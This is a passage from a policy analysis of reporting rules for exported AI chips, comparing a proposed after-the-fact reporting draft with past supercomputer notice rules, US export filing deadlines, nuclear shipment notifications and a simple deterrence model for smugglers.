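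GAO's figures cover only sales for which exporters gave notice. They leave out exporters who ignored the rule, buyers who decided not to order because of it, and computers that reached Tier 3 through another country. About 94 percent of American exports of these machines between January 1996 and September 1997 went to Tiers 1 and 2, where the notice rule did not apply. A broker in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, who planned to pass computers on to China could have bought them without any notice. The rule required notice for the onward shipment, but a smuggler was unlikely to file one. Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on unlicensed computers, and GAO could not establish whether improper re-exports from Tier 1 had occurred.

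### One check among 191 computers in China

Exporters shipped 390 computers that required checks in the first year after the act, from 18 November 1997 to 17 November 1998. Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. It checked one of the 191 computers in China and 103 of the 199 elsewhere.

GAO gives two main reasons for the failure in China. Before June 1998 the Chinese government refused such visits on grounds of sovereignty, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. In June the two governments agreed on terms for visits, but Commerce then found that another 82 computers did not qualify because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese end-user certificate, which American rules did not require until February 1999. The remaining three checks were waiting for American diplomats to act.

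If ten computers had been diverted in China and ten elsewhere, and Commerce had chosen its checks at random, its chance of finding at least one would have been about 5 percent in China (10/191) and more than 99.9 percent elsewhere. The checks were not random, since Commerce sent small teams to a few countries for two or three weeks at a time, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The advance review covered all 503 notices for China because it took place in Washington and did not need Beijing's permission.

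Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an officer had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its declared use. The total excluded a check, still open, that had revealed a distributor's sale of two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of American rules. Commerce had begun an investigation. If the distributor found this customer only after the computers arrived, advance notice could not have named the customer. A visit could reveal the sale, but only after the military user had the computers.

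Even a completed check proved little about how the buyer used the computer. Officers recorded the serial number and address, asked who had remote access and looked for signs of military work. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials were not trained to find out. An expert could examine the machine's internal data, but that would be costly and intrusive. For 286 of the 390 computers, officials had not even confirmed that the machine was where the exporter had sent it.

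Commerce complained that the checks took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as faster computers became cheaper and more common. When GAO asked for evidence, Commerce could not name a case in which it had skipped another check for lack of staff. Commerce's forecast was still plausible, because if every machine above a fixed speed must be visited, the number of visits grows with each new generation of chips.

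### How the notice band closed

The notice requirement applied to computers between two thresholds. Exporters could ship computers below the lower threshold freely, but needed a licence for those above the upper threshold, even for a civilian buyer. The president could raise the upper threshold immediately, but a new lower threshold took effect only after Congress had time to review his reasons. The review period was six months at first and later 60 days. Repeated increases eventually closed the gap between the two thresholds.

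| Date | Notice required above (MTOPS) | Licence required above (MTOPS, civilian buyers in Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 2,000 | 12,300 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| Already in force by early January 2001 | 12,500 | 28,000 |
| 19 January 2001 | 12,500 | 85,000 |
| 26 February 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 |
| 20 March 2001 | No notice required | 85,000 |

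The last three steps come from *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce agency that became BIS in 2002. From 20 March, a civilian buyer in China could receive a computer of 85,000 MTOPS, more than forty times the original floor, without any notice to the government. From the same day, exporters no longer had to report these unlicensed sales after shipment, because the bureau had tied both requirements to the same thresholds.

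The computer industry had asked for higher thresholds throughout. Dan Hoydysh of the computer company Unisys, who spoke for an industry coalition at the October 1999 hearing, said that ordinary computers were beginning to exceed the limits. Apple had just released a single-processor personal computer rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. He cited a forecast that companies would sell about five million machines in the affected range in 2000, over a million of them from foreign makers. He argued that Fujitsu or Siemens would take the orders if American firms had to hold back.

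Hoydysh also described a problem with the requirement to name the final user in advance. His members often sold through distributors, who sold to other distributors before a machine reached its user, so they did not yet know who the user would be. He said that they had lost sales, cut back their business in Tier 3 or removed features to keep products below the threshold. A wait shorter than ten days would not have helped them. A report after the final sale could have named the user, but the government would have had no chance to object before the sale.

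Milhollin thought the burden was insignificant. Each working day, he said, exporters were filing three or four notices, while Commerce already handled about 40 licence applications. Commerce's estimates support him on the paperwork, at 52.5 minutes for a notice and 15 for the later report. For all 938 notices, that comes to about 1,055 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. But Hoydysh's complaint was about sales that companies never attempted, which neither Milhollin's count nor this estimate includes.

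GAO found the case for the 1999 increase incomplete. The act required the president to assess how military use of the newly freed computers would affect national security, but his report to Congress instead discussed the health of the American computer industry. He said the machines were too widely available for anyone to control, but did not define "widely available" or "controllability". The Defense Department said companies would make millions of four- and eight-processor machines, but an industry study it had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. GAO also thought the president's report overstated foreign competition, because American companies and their partners dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had their own export controls.

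However, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published that December, called the existing controls ineffective because they applied to machines one at a time. A buyer could link many computers below the threshold into a cluster more powerful than anything the rules allowed it to import. A month later, the Bureau of Export Administration gave clustering as a reason to raise the threshold to 85,000.

Buyers can get around any threshold for single machines by clustering smaller ones, whether the report is due before or after the sale. A rule can instead count all the computing power a buyer has. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* required an exporter who wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS to a customer's existing 69,000 MTOPS system to list 209,000 on the licence application. A notice rule for AI chips could use the same method, which would also catch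 buyers who split a large order into several small ones.

Congress did not repeal the notice requirement when the band closed. In June 2017, sixteen years after exporters stopped filing notices, President Trump delegated to the Secretary of Commerce the job of reporting to Congress on changes to the notice level.

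## Reports filed after the transfer: what they show and how late

An after-the-fact report helps officials only if they compare it with earlier records and follow up on any discrepancies. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to keep the reports in a database, but they do not describe how staff would check a new report against older ones. Under their draft rule, owners would fill in the agency's spreadsheet template and email it to BIS.

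### Matching serial numbers

The database would need an entry for each server with its serial number, last reported owner and address, and the date of that report. Suppose the cloud company in the example sale reports that it has sold its 128 servers. A program looks up each serial number and checks that the cloud company is the last recorded owner, that nobody else has reported the same number, and that the total matches the purchase order, which the draft requires the seller to attach if one exists. If everything matches, the program records the buyer as the new owner and keeps the old entry as history.

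If another company is the last recorded owner of 20 of the servers, it may have sold them to the cloud company without reporting the sale, or someone may have mistyped the serial numbers. If two companies in different countries report the same serial number, at least one report is wrong, and an owner may have copied a label to hide a missing machine. This is presumably why the draft calls for the most tamper-resistant identifier on the device.

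BIS staff would start by writing to the companies, since most contradictions will probably be clerical errors. If the answers don't resolve a contradiction, they can send an investigator to the last reported address. But according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS has only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, so it can visit few addresses. They suggest that BIS could also ask the new owner to verify the chips' location with software, which would make some visits unnecessary.

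Matching can reveal contradictions between reports, but not a transfer that nobody reported. If the shell company sends the servers to China on day 40 and files nothing, its database entry will still look correct. The draft makes such transfers harder to detect by requiring a report only from the previous owner. If the buyer also had to confirm receipt, officials would have two accounts of each sale and a reason to call when a confirmation was missing.

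Honest owners will also leave gaps in the records. The draft applies only from a start date, so the first report on a chip that is already abroad has no earlier entry to match. Sales below the 100-item threshold cause the same problem later. For example, an owner could lawfully sell 40 servers without a report, and the buyer could later resell them in a batch of 150. BIS would then receive a report on all 150, but its database would have no record that the seller ever owned 40 of them. The threshold spares small sellers paperwork, but it also gives investigators more false alarms, because a concealed sale would produce the same mismatch.

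### Plans and facts

Reporting afterwards lets the owner state what happened. Suppose the seller files an advance notice for 128 servers on day 20, finds on day 28 that six are faulty, and ships 122. Unless the seller corrects the notice, the database will list six servers at the buyer's address that are still in the seller's building. An inspector who counted the buyer's machines would report six missing. A report filed after delivery would list the right 122, with the date they left and the company that received them.

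American export filings show that advance information is often incomplete. Before most exports, a company files Electronic Export Information in the Automated Export System. According to BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, the filing contains basic information such as the parties' names and addresses and the goods' control and tariff numbers. The Census Bureau uses it for trade statistics, and BIS uses it for export control. Under the Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026), the "date of export" on the filing is the date the goods are scheduled to leave. The filer must correct any details that change.

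When the Census Bureau proposed to collect more details, companies objected that they would not have them in time. The final rule, *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2013), therefore left container numbers, seal numbers and the transport reference for air cargo optional. The bureau also dropped a plan to require the end user's name. Exporters had complained of the programming costs and said they did not always know the name, and the bureau noted that the licensing system already collected it. That system does not collect the name for goods that need no licence, including AI chips sold to unrestricted countries.

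A grain exporter may know only an estimated quantity and buyer before a shipment departs, but the cloud company can read the serial numbers off the AI servers in its own racks weeks before they leave. For a sale like this one, a later report mainly improves the record of when the servers left, how many went and whether they arrived.

### Filing before and after departure

The Census Bureau sets most export filing deadlines by mode of transport.

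| Transport or goods | Latest time to file |
|---|---|
| Ship | 24 hours before loading |
| Aircraft | 2 hours before scheduled departure |
| Train | 2 hours before reaching the US border |
| Truck | 1 hour before reaching the US border |
| Mail and other transport | 2 hours before export |
| Used vehicles | 72 hours before export |
| Pipeline | 4 calendar days after the end of the month |
| Eligible goods from an approved exporter | 5 calendar days after export |

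Arms follow separate deadlines. For filings due before departure, the system issues a number for the exporter to give the carrier, which may not load the cargo without that number or a valid exemption. The regulations state that electronic filing helps officials identify suspicious shipments and, when necessary, seize them before export. Two hours is very little time for that, so officials must rely mainly on automated screening and what they already know about the parties.

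To file afterwards, the American seller must get approval from the Census Bureau, customs and other agencies. The bureau has 90 days to decide. According to the eCFR's *Automated Export System (AES)*, an agency that neither objects nor asks for more time within 30 days is deemed to have approved the applicant. The bureau can refuse a seller that has no filing history, exports too little, has filed late or inaccurately, or has broken export rules repeatedly in the past three years, and it can refuse on national security grounds. A seller that loses the privilege must wait a year to reapply.

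Even an exporter approved to file after departure must file beforehand for many goods, including arms, rough diamonds, used vehicles, and anything that requires a licence from BIS or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It must also file beforehand when the foreign buyer arranges the export through its own agent. BIS also rules out later filing for shipments involving companies on its Entity List, and for goods it controls for any reason other than anti-terrorism or encryption. BIS adopted the AI chip controls largely because of China's military modernisation, so AI chips almost certainly do not qualify for later filing, even when they are going to an unrestricted country.

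Officials have restricted the privilege since August 2003, when the Census Bureau closed the programme to new applicants in a notice to exporters, *SUSPENDED* (2003). According to FreightWaves' *Census delays AES licensing program, cracks down on Option 4 filing*, customs and other agencies wanted to reserve late filing for high-volume, repetitive, low-risk shipments such as grain, lumber and car parts. Under one proposal, an exporter would have needed at least ten shipments a month and an error rate of 5 percent or less.

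The bureau had also found foreign buyers using American exporters' authorisation numbers. The buyers passed the numbers to freight forwarders in the United States, who filed after departure, partly to gain time to find out what the cargo contained. An official told FreightWaves that the bureau would take the privilege away from any company it caught. The later deadline was meant for sellers the government had vetted, and a reporting rule for AI chips could be misused in the same way if it gave trusted companies more time.

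In 2011 the Census Bureau proposed to cut the deadline from ten days to five. SupplyChainBrain's *Census Bureau to Change Export Filing Rules, Seeks Comments Before March 22* reported that the proposal would also have limited late filing to a few agricultural and bulk goods. The 2013 rule dropped the list of goods but kept the five-day limit, "for export control and enforcement purposes", and continued the moratorium on new applicants. Some companies said five days was too short, but the bureau checked its records and found that only a small percentage of approved exporters had been filing after the fifth day. The finding suggests that large, practised exporters can report within five days, but it is weaker evidence that a cloud company selling its old servers for the first time could do so.

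This history is a reason to require advance filing for AI chips, which are valuable and easy to resell. However, an American filing deadline works because carriers check for the filing number and customs officers can hold the cargo. In the example sale, the servers travel between two foreign countries, where no carrier asks for an American filing number. If the seller had to file two hours before departure, BIS would learn of the transfer slightly earlier but would have no officer at the airport to stop it.

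### How old the information is

Under the CNAS draft, a report is due between 28 and 61 days after the transfer, depending on the calendar. For a transfer on day *d* of a month with *L* days, followed by a month with *M* days, the limit is

(*L* − *d*) + *M* days.

Averaged over every day of an ordinary year, the delay is about 45 days. The pipeline rule also lets companies report once a month, but they must file within four days of the month's end. If BIS adopted that limit for AI chips, owners could still report each month's transfers together, and the average delay would fall to about 19 days.

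The three-month threshold can delay a report much further. Suppose an owner moves 60 servers in January and 60 in March. At the end of February it has moved only 60, so it does not have to file a report. In March the total reaches 120, and a report is due on 30 April. If that report covers both batches, officials learn of the January transfer 89 to 119 days after it happened.

If each server counts as one item, a transfer of exactly 100 servers would not appear in the database. If BIS counted GPUs instead, 13 servers would exceed the threshold. The 128 servers in the example sale exceed it either way.

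Delay also makes inspections harder to interpret. Suppose again that 1 million controlled chips are abroad and 10,000 are missing. Suppose also that owners sell or move each chip once every three years on average, that the rule covers every transfer, and that everyone files on the last permitted day. Owners then transfer about 913 chips a day, and each chip's entry is outdated until the report arrives. The number of outdated entries at any moment is therefore about 913 times the average delay in days.

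| Deadline | Average delay | Chips with outdated entries | Share of absent chips with an honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next business day | 1.4 days | 1,300 | 12% |
| Five days | 5 days | 4,600 | 31% |
| Four days after the month's end | 19 days | 17,100 | 63% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 27,400 | 73% |
| CNAS draft | 45 days | 41,200 | 80% |

The three-year figure is invented, and if owners keep their chips for longer, the problem shrinks in proportion. But under these assumptions, when an inspector finds a chip absent from its recorded address under the CNAS draft, the odds are four to one that its owner has lawfully sold or moved it and does not have to report it yet. A smuggler could offer the same explanation. The inspector can ask for the contract and call the supposed buyer, but this takes time, and a shell company can produce a contract and answer the call. With a five-day deadline,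 most absent chips would be missing, not lawfully transferred and awaiting a report.

### One day, five days and thirty days in the example sale

The table assumes that the servers leave on day 30, arrive on day 33 and, if the buyer is a shell company, go on to China on day 40.

| Deadline after departure | Report due | What the seller can report | Time until the servers leave for China |
|---|---|---|---|
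| One business day | Day 31, or as late as day 33 over a weekend | What left, when and for whom | 7 to 9 days |
| Five calendar days | Day 35 | The same, and that the servers arrived | 5 days |
| 30 calendar days | Day 60 | The same, and whether the buyer has installed them | None, as they left 20 days earlier |

A deadline of one business day, which US rules set for certain radioactive sources, gives officials the most time, but the servers will probably still be in transit when the seller files, so it can list what it loaded but cannot confirm delivery. By day 35, it can attach a delivery receipt. Servers sent by sea might not arrive for weeks, though, and the seller would then have to send a short confirmation later.

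The 30-day report can give the fullest account of an honest sale, but the extra detail is worthless if the sale is dishonest, because the buyer can tell the seller on day 59 that the servers are running well. Five days seems the best of the three deadlines for this sale, since the report loses little accuracy and arrives while the servers are still at the location it gives. Grunewald and Fist expect large sellers to have the necessary data already and to be able to automate their reports, so these sellers should be able to meet a shorter deadline than the one in Grunewald and Fist's draft. Small resellers would file by hand, and may need help with filing more than they need extra time.

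### The value of a record after the chips are gone

One objection to after-the-fact reporting is that an accurate report on the first sale would not have kept the 2,400 GPUs that passed through Malaysia out of China. Even if the report had led to an investigation, BIS would have had little ability to look for the chips in China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments limit its work. U.S. export rules lend the objection some support, since they require filing before departure for the goods that officials worry about most.

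A report filed after one shipment can still help BIS stop the next if a smuggler keeps buying through the same company. Suppose a shell company orders 128 eight-GPU servers every three months. The first batch leaves the seller on day 30, and the second is due to leave on day 120. If reports are due within 30 days of shipment, BIS has the first one by day 60 and two months to visit the buyer's address before the second batch leaves. If an officer finds an empty room, BIS can put the buyer on the Entity List in that time. The smuggler would then get 1,024 GPUs through that company in a year instead of 4,096.

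The smuggler can respond by cheaply setting up a new shell company for each order. But the CNAS draft also requires the name, address and telephone number of whoever operates the building where the servers go. Finding another data centre with room for 128 servers is harder than registering a company online. If several unrelated buyers send servers to the same building and none of the servers ever appears in a later report or location check, BIS has a reason to visit the operator.

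Reports can also help prosecutors, who must prove that a violation was wilful. A seller can often claim that it did not know where its chips were going, but a dated report shows what the seller told officials. If a broker reports that 300 servers went to a data centre that never received them, the report is false whether or not anyone can find the servers. In Singapore, authorities charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers that they suspected the three had diverted.

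The CNAS draft would help prosecutors less when the seller is honest and the buyer is the smuggler, because the buyer makes no statement to BIS. If the buyer had to confirm the delivery address and say who would use the servers, a smuggler would have to lie to officials or leave an obvious gap.

Finally, inspectors can use reports to identify suspicious owners. On CNAS's figures, officials who choose chips at random need about 229 inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding a missing one. If matching produced a list of suspicious entries and a quarter of the chips on it were missing, eight inspections would give the same chance (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). Nobody has tested how accurate such a list would be for AI chips. If only one flagged chip in 50 were missing, officials would need about 114 inspections, still half as many as with random selection.

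## Nuclear shipments: notice before the move, records after it

Nuclear regulators often require two reports on the same shipment. The first comes before the material moves, so that inspectors can measure it or police can escort it. The second comes afterwards and updates the inventory, because advance notice does not prove that the material arrived.

### One shipment under international safeguards

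The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons. Countries accept these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for their agreements. The inspections are meant to detect diversion in time and to deter it, in the IAEA's words, "by the risk of early detection".

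The model agreement requires advance notice of any export above one "effective kilogram". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the effective weight is the actual weight times the square of the enrichment. The threshold is 625 kilograms (1 / 0.04²) at 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, but about 1.2 kilograms (1 / 0.9²) at 90 percent, a level suitable for weapons. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter cannot avoid the notice by splitting an order. A rule for AI chips could similarly weight servers by total processing performance, so that faster servers would count for more.

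Suppose a factory exports 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent, which is 32 effective kilograms. It starts preparing the uranium for shipping on day 26, and the cargo leaves on day 30.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The factory signs the contract |
| 12 | Normally the last day for the exporting government to notify the IAEA |
| 25 | The IAEA warns the government, at least 24 hours ahead, that an inspector is coming |
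| 26 | Preparation begins, and the inspector can identify the uranium, measure it and seal the containers |
| 30 | The cargo leaves, even if the inspector has not finished |
| 50 | The cargo arrives, and an inspector can check it as the buyer unpacks |
| 60 to 90, depending on the calendar | The exporting government's inventory change report is due |

The notice gives the expected quantity and composition of the material, the destination country, the place and dates of preparation, and the approximate dates of departure and arrival. It is due two weeks before preparation begins, when an inspector can still access the material. The importing government sends its own notice as early as it can, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the cargo.

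The IAEA cannot object to the transfer. Under the model agreement, its response to the notice may not delay the shipment or the unpacking. The exporter does not have to wait for an answer but must still plan two weeks ahead.

The inventory change report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred, so the average delay is about 45 days. The IAEA can accept this delay partly because advance notice gave its inspectors the chance to measure and seal the cargo before it moved. The CNAS draft for AI chips has the same average delay but doesn't require advance notice.

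A government that suspects a loss must report it without delay, and a significant delay in an international shipment can by itself require a report. If the receiving country will not place the material under IAEA safeguards, the exporting government must arrange for that country to confirm the transfer within three months.

American facilities with material under IAEA safeguards have earlier deadlines. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least 20 days before they prepare an export, according to the eCFR's *Timing of advance notification*, though the NRC will accept shorter notice for good cause if the full period would delay the shipment. They must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, according to CustomsMobile's *Inventory change reports*, a reprint of the federal rule. American officials therefore have the record weeks before the model agreement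 would require a government to send it to the IAEA.

In the example sale, packing begins on day 24, so a notice on the IAEA's schedule would be due on day 10, the day the buyer pays. An inspector could read the serial numbers in the seller's racks and seal the crates. An unbroken seal on day 33 would show that nobody had swapped the servers on the way. But the buyer has to break the seal to use the servers, and if it is a shell company, it can then send them to China on day 40. By contrast, the IAEA can usually keep inspecting exported nuclear material in the country that receives it.

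### What governors do with four days' notice

Within the United States, advance notice mainly helps officials protect a shipment on the road. Regulators sort radioactive material into five categories, and category 1 is the most dangerous. CustomsMobile's *Advance notification of shipment of category 1 quantities of radioactive material* requires the shipper to notify the NRC and the governor of each state on the route. The notice must arrive at least four days before the journey starts or be postmarked at least seven days before.

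The notice identifies the shipper, carrier and receiver, describes the material, and estimates when the shipment will leave, enter each state and arrive. The shipper must report any changes and send a cancellation notice if it calls off the trip. CustomsMobile's *Preplanning and coordination of shipment of category 1 or category 2 quantities* also requires the shipper to discuss with each governor whether the state will provide a police escort, and to identify safe havens along the route.

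The NRC requires earlier notice for spent reactor fuel and the more sensitive weapons-usable materials. The eCFR's *Requirement for advance notice of shipment of formula quantities* sets a deadline of ten days before the journey starts. The shipper must then telephone the NRC's operations centre at least two days before departure, again two hours before, and once more when the shipment arrives. It must also call if the schedule changes by more than six hours. These calls let the NRC learn of changes to the plan. The NRC's *Requirement for advance notice and protection of export shipments* also requires ten days' notice for exports of less sensitive nuclear material.

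These notice rules provide no way to object to the buyer. The NRC or a state has normally licensed the buyer already, so the recipients of a notice can concentrate on the journey. In the example sale, nobody has vetted the buyer. Under a chip rule copied from these notices, officials would learn when the servers were leaving but would have no power over who received them.

Category 2 shipments have a simpler safeguard that would suit chips. The shipper and receiver set a latest arrival time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance notification of shipment of category 1 quantities of radioactive material* (2021) includes the end of the preceding rule, which requires the receiver to alert the shipper if the material has not arrived by then. In the example sale, the parties could set day 35 as the limit and file a diversion report with BIS if the servers were still missing. This would catch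 a theft in transit, but not a dishonest buyer who signs for the servers and ships them on.

### The next business day

The NRC records transfers after the fact in a database called the National Source Tracking System. It covers sealed radioactive sources in categories 1 and 2, which hospitals, companies and researchers use. The eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires licence holders to report by the close of the next business day after they make, transfer, receive, disassemble or dispose of a source.

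The sender and the receiver both report a transfer. Each gives the maker, model and serial number of the source and identifies the other party. The sender gives the shipping date and an estimated arrival date, and the receiver gives the date of receipt. Neither has to wait for facts that only the other knows, so a deadline of one business day is workable even when the journey takes a week. NRC staff can also check the two reports against each other, which BIS could not do under the CNAS draft.

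A licence holder that discovers a mistake or a missed report has five business days to correct it. Every January, it must compare its sources with the database, resolve any differences and confirm by the end of the month that the data are right. In the example sale, a shell company would have to report receipt by the business day after day 33. The next January, it would have to lie about still having the servers or miss the confirmation. If the sale took place in February, though, the confirmation would come almost a year later, too late to find the chips. Chips change hands easily enough that a quarterly confirmation would make more sense.

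The database also had a complete starting point. A 2006 rule required licence holders to report their initial inventories and manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number (Federal Register, 2006). The CNAS draft has no such starting point. Asking owners to list the chips they already have would supply one, though it would take time. The NRC had planned to start collecting reports in November 2007 but moved the date to 31 January 2009, more than two years after it published the rule (NRC, 2007).

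Chip regulators should also copy the duty to report disassembly. An owner could remove the eight GPUs from a server and sell them separately while the empty machine stayed at its registered address. An inspector who checked only the serial number on the case would find nothing wrong.

### GAO's undercover purchases

Twice in recent years, GAO, Congress's auditor, has tested whether a false buyer could acquire radioactive material. In the tests it reported in 2016, investigators used three fictitious companies. GAO's *Nuclear Security* found that the controls worked against two of them. With the third, the investigators obtained a licence, and sellers committed to supply several category 3 quantities that would have added up to a category 2 quantity.

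In a second investigation, reported in July 2022, GAO used false licences to buy category 3 material from two American vendors. The investigators paid for the material but refused delivery, and it went safely back to the sellers. GAO warned that a single category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb, which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material, could cause billions of dollars of damage.

GAO explained that the purchases succeeded because buyers of category 3 material do not face the stricter controls that apply to larger quantities. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an attempt to buy category 1 or 2 material would have triggered a licence check. Sellers of category 3 material did not have to check the licence with the authority that issued it.

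If the seller had reported the false licence number the next day, officials might have noticed it, but the buyer would already have had the material. A ten-day notice might have exposed the false licence in time, but it would have delayed every honest customer. Having the seller confirm the licence with the issuing authority before delivery achieves the same thing with little or no wait.

Daniel Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, promised a new rule in his reply to GAO's draft report, and NRC staff proposed one in December 2022. It would have required sellers of category 3 material to confirm, through an NRC system or with the authority that issued the licence, that the buyer was allowed to have that type and quantity. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and the NRC dropped the proposal the next month, according to the Federal Register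 (2024).

GAO and the NRC disagree partly about which harms matter. The NRC told The Washington Times that it judges the risk of a dirty bomb mainly by prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries, and that its existing rules are adequate. GAO gives more weight to the cost of contamination, which could run to billions of dollars even if nobody died. On that view, a check before the sale of smaller sources is clearly worthwhile.

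A licence check would probably have stopped the 2022 purchases, because the authority had never issued the documents. It would have been less useful against the false company in the 2016 report, because the authority had granted that company a real licence. To stop that company, officials would have had to vet it better or add up its purchases from different sellers. They could not have used the National Source Tracking System to add them up, because it does not cover category 3.

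The threshold in the CNAS draft has the same weakness. A smuggler could buy 100 servers from each of five owners in one quarter, acquiring 4,000 GPUs, and none of the sellers would have to report. Counting each buyer's total, as BIS did in its computer licences, would catch such purchases.

Checking the buyer before delivery would be harder for chips, because most buyers outside the restricted countries need no licence and there is no official list of them. BIS would first have to vet data centres and give the approved ones a number. The cloud company in the example sale could then check the buyer's number, and whether it covered 1,024 GPUs at that address, before signing the contract. An honest buyer would wait for approval once, not at each purchase. A front company that passed the vetting, like the one in GAO's 2016 report, could still use its number until someone visited the site.

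### Keeping the schedule secret

Advance notice creates a security risk, because anyone who sees it learns where dangerous material will be and when. The category 1 rule therefore requires state officials and anyone else who receives the schedule to protect it from unauthorised disclosure, although the NRC accepts category 1 notices by ordinary means such as email and fax. For the more sensitive shipments that require ten days' notice, the shipper must use a secure telephone for classified calls and for calls that include protected security details.

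The eCFR's *Advance notification of shipment of irradiated reactor fuel and nuclear waste* requires shippers to give governors a seven-day window for departure, with notice due four days before the window starts. Governors can plan around the window, but a thief who obtained the notice would still have to work out the day of departure.

The 128 servers in the example sale might be worth $51 million, and a thief could resell them far more easily than a radioactive source. A notice listing the warehouse, carrier and departure time would be useful to criminals, and to a competitor who wanted to know what the buyer was building. The risk of a leak grows with every agency and foreign government that receives a copy.

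BIS could avoid much of this risk by asking for less information. To vet a buyer, officials need its name, its owners, the delivery address and the number of chips, but not the route or the hour of departure. The seller could file the required information early, along with the week of departure, and BIS could ask for flight details only when it meant to stop the cargo. Sellers should file through a secure website, because emailing a spreadsheet, as in the CNAS draft, would be a poor way to send a schedule.

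A thief cannot use after-the-fact reports to intercept a shipment, because the move is already over. Together, the reports do form a list of addresses with millions of dollars of equipment, which stays sensitive for as long as the servers stay there. But data centres have locks and guards, so an address is probably less useful to a thief than a truck's timetable.

### How far chips resemble nuclear material

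The size of the database is not the main obstacle. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) puts the number of category 1 and 2 quantities in the United States at about 80,000. If 1 million controlled chips were abroad, eight to a server, there would be 125,000 servers to track.

A bigger difference is who owns the items. American holders of these sources need a licence from the NRC or from one of 40 states that license on its behalf. PolicyRisk's *NRC Beefs Up Rules to Shield Radioactive Materials Better*, a summary of the 2026 proposal, gives an NRC estimate that a change in security training would affect about 960 licence holders, which suggests that the group is small. A hospital that stops reporting risks losing its licence and with it the right to use the source. A foreign cloud company needs no American licence to keep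 running servers it already has. BIS can threaten to cut off its future supply, but that threat hardly matters to a shell company set up for one order, though it does matter to a company that plans to expand.

Nuclear regulators are questioning how much checking is necessary. The 2026 proposal would end the requirement for holders of category 2 material to check every week that it is still there, partly because workers handle many of these sources daily. None of the listed changes would affect the four-day notice. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

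Local officials also have their own reason to act on a nuclear notice, because a stolen category 1 source could endanger people in the governor's state. AI servers pose no such danger in transit, so a government that received notice of a chip shipment would spend police time on it only if it cared about American export controls or about fraud in its own market.

Chips are easier to check after delivery than much nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium may be in bulk form, so the IAEA has to compare the quantity the shipper measured with the quantity the receiver measured. A server is a single object with a serial number, and an officer who finds it at the buyer's address learns nearly everything that an inspection before departure would have shown. This weakens the case for inspecting chips before they leave, though officials might still want advance notice to look into the buyer.

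The IAEA also has far more inspectors to send. For a plant that handles more than five effective kilograms of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5 percent, the model agreement requires the annual limit on routine inspection to be at least 1.5 person-years, or 450 inspector-days. BIS has six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each worked 300 days a year, they could supply 1,800 days, enough for four such plants at 450 days each. The officers also need the host government's consent, while the IAEA has a right of access under its agreements. With so few officers, BIS would spend most of a two-week notice period researching the buyer from a desk.

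## Deterrence, and the evidence from merger notification

A reporting rule deters smuggling if it makes the likely loss to a smuggler outweigh the likely gain. An after-the-fact report adds to the likely loss by helping officials catch the smuggler later. Advance notice with a waiting period also gives officials a chance to block the transfer. Nobody has measured either effect for AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from American merger law. Congress exempted thousands of mergers from advance notice in 2001, and an economist studied how companies responded.

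### The smuggler's calculation

Suppose a shell company has bought the 128 servers in the example sale and wants to send them to China. The rules require it to report the transfer, so it can either name a false buyer or file nothing. Its profit if the scheme works, *G*, is $10 million, about a fifth of the servers' price. The penalty if officials catch it, *F*, is $50 million. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

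If the report is due after the transfer, the company ships the servers and then files a false report. Let *p* be the chance that officials catch it later. Its average profit is

*G* − *pF*,

and it goes ahead if *G* exceeds *pF*. With *p* = 0.1, it expects to lose $5 million in penalties and still come out $5 million ahead. To deter it, officials would have to double either *p* or *F*.

Under a rule with a waiting period, the company files its false notice before it ships. Officials block the transfer with probability *b*, in which case the company loses *L*, say $2 million on storage, lawyers and a hurried lawful resale. If they miss the lie, the company ships and runs the same risk as before of getting caught later. Its average profit is now

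(1 − *b*)(*G* − *pF*) − *bL*.

If officials block three false notices in ten, the expected profit is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = $2.9 million. The wait cuts the expected profit by 42 percent, but the company still goes ahead. The profit reaches zero only when *b* = (*G* − *pF*) / (*G* − *pF* + *L*) = 5/7, so officials would have to block more than 71 percent of false notices to deter the company.

The company could also file nothing. If officials then catch it with probability *q*, its average profit is *G* − *qF*, which is positive when *q* is below 0.2.

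| What the company does | Average profit | In the example | Officials deter it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, then files a false report | *G* − *pF* | $5 million (*p* = 0.1) | *p* is at least 0.2 |
| Files a false notice and waits | (1 − *b*)(*G* − *pF*) − *bL* | $2.9 million (*b* = 0.3) | *b* is at least 0.71 |
| Files nothing | *G* − *qF* | $4 million (*q* = 0.12) | *q* is at least 0.2 |

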